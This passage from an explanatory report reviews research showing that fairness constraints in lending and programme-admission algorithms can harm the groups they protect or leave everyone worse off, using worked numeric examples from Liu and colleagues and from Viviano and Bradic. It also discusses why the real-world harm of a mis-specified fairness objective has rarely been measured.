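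In another simulation of bank loans, *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that adding a standard fairness constraint to a long-term objective does not necessarily produce long-term fairness. Training for long-term fairness alone did not guarantee short-term fairness. Stakeholders who care about both therefore need a system that accounts for both.

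### Constraints that harm the group they protect

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies how a fairness constraint on lending affects borrowers' later credit scores. In its model, a repaid loan raises a borrower's score and a default lowers it. The bank lends to people above a threshold score, which may differ by group. As the bank lends to more people in a group, the group's average score rises at first, because the most reliable borrowers get loans first, and eventually falls.

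Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it wants borrowers with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying. In the disadvantaged group, 20 per cent of people have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 30 per cent have a 70 per cent chance, and the rest have a 40 per cent chance. In the other group, 80 per cent have a 90 per cent chance and the rest have a 40 per cent chance.

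| Share of the disadvantaged group that gets a loan | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +7.0 |
| 50% | **+8.5** |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 80% | −3.5 |

If the bank must lend to both groups at the same rate, the effect on the disadvantaged group depends on its size. When the group makes up 30 per cent of the population, the bank's most profitable common rate is 50 per cent, and the constraint helps. When it makes up only 10 per cent, the bank accepts some bad loans in the small group so that it can keep lending to 80 per cent of the large one, and the disadvantaged group's average score falls. Requiring equal rates among people who would repay makes things worse in this example, because the bank then lends to about 85 per cent of the disadvantaged group and its average score falls by 5.6 points.

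Liu and colleagues prove that either constraint can raise, maintain or lower the disadvantaged group's average score, and that neither constraint is always better. An unconstrained bank never lowers that average if it requires a higher chance of repayment than a borrower needs for a loan to raise their expected score. Requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay can make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without the constraint.

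A constraint is more likely to help when the bank underestimates a group's scores, because the bank would otherwise lend the group too little. Liu and colleagues also suggest maximising the group's average improvement directly, with a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, this would mean lending to 50 per cent of the group if the limit allows it. This approach requires an accurate prediction of how loans affect borrowers, which a bank may not have.

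The model covers only one round of lending and assumes that a rejection doesn't affect anyone's score. It also measures well-being by the average score, which can fall while some people benefit. For example, when the bank lends to 80 of every 100 group members, 12 of the 30 least reliable borrowers still repay, so they gain both a loan and a better score.

Later simulations follow borrowers for longer, and Google's *ML-fairness-gym* provides components for building them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a simple lending environment with ten credit scores. It cites Liu and colleagues and D'Amour and colleagues (2020) for the finding that constraints designed for a single moment fail to produce long-term fairness in that environment. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a fairer lending model narrowed the gap in approvals. The disadvantaged group's credit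 scores barely improved under either that model or the ordinary one, so this is evidence that the intervention was too weak rather than that it did harm.

### Constraints that leave both groups worse off

A fairness constraint can also lower welfare for everyone. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, use data on 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme for students in North America. They calculate the admission rule that maximises the share who later work in a start-up, given at most 150 places. The table gives the estimated shares for one set of applicant characteristics.

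| Rule | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| May use gender | **0.376** | 0.272 |
| May not use gender | 0.288 | **0.285** |
| May not use gender, and must help women at least as much as men on average | 0.331 | 0.265 |

Both groups do worse under the third rule than under the first. Forbidding the use of gender harms women because the rule can't account for differences in how the programme affects women and men. The extra requirement recovers about half of women's loss but makes men worse off. The restrictions don't always harm both groups. With a different set of characteristics, the two restricted rules gave the same result, which was worse for women but slightly better for men.

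These differences involve few people. About 87 of the applicants were women, so the gap between the first and third rules is about four women and fewer than two men. Although the example is good evidence that a constraint can have this effect, it only weakly suggests that one would in this programme.

Viviano and Bradic propose choosing the fairest of the Pareto optimal policies. This prevents losses that benefit nobody, but it also assumes the planner would never accept such a loss for the sake of equality, as some stakeholders might want.

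*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) notes that researchers have long known that forbidding the use of a sensitive characteristic can be harmful. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending*, however, forbidding it was the best option under every balance of profit and fairness tested. Whether such a rule helps depends on the setting, so a planner has to test it in the setting where it will be used.

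A fairness objective can also be wrong because it omits a constraint that stakeholders care about, and a welfare score may not reveal the omission. *Credit Fairness* (2026) simulated four ways of sharing a pool of resources over time, and their Nash welfare was almost identical, between 1.017 and 1.019. The sharing incentive requires that nobody does worse by joining the pool than by keeping their own share. Two of the methods never violated it, while the other two had violation rates of about 36 per cent.

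### Calculated losses and observed harm

Several of these studies use real data, including credit scores, health records and programme applications, but the researchers calculated what would happen under rules that nobody had put into practice. None of the studies followed people who lived under a mistaken fairness objective and compared them with similar people under a better one, so the size of the real-world harm is largely unknown. The simulations show how the harm could happen, but *FairSense* (2025) points out that such results are only as valid as the simulated environment.

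One reason for the lack of measurements is that, according to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), most research on fairness considers only the immediate effect of a decision. Another is that some harm, such as the wrongful refusal of a loan, leaves no record. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) notes that a bank tends to have less data on groups it has rarely lent to, so a policy that ignores the missing outcomes can keep excluding them. In the paper's simulations, giving more loans to people whose chances of repaying were uncertain improved measures of fairness without reducing the bank's utility. In practice, lending this way can treat two similar applicants differently, which may be illegal in some countries.

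To measure the cost of misspecification, researchers would have to ask stakeholders what they consider fair, preferably more than once because people's answers change. They would then have to compare outcomes under different objectives in randomly chosen places. The ARMMAN field study had the necessary comparison groups, but it measured listening rather than whether mothers considered the choice of whom to call fair.
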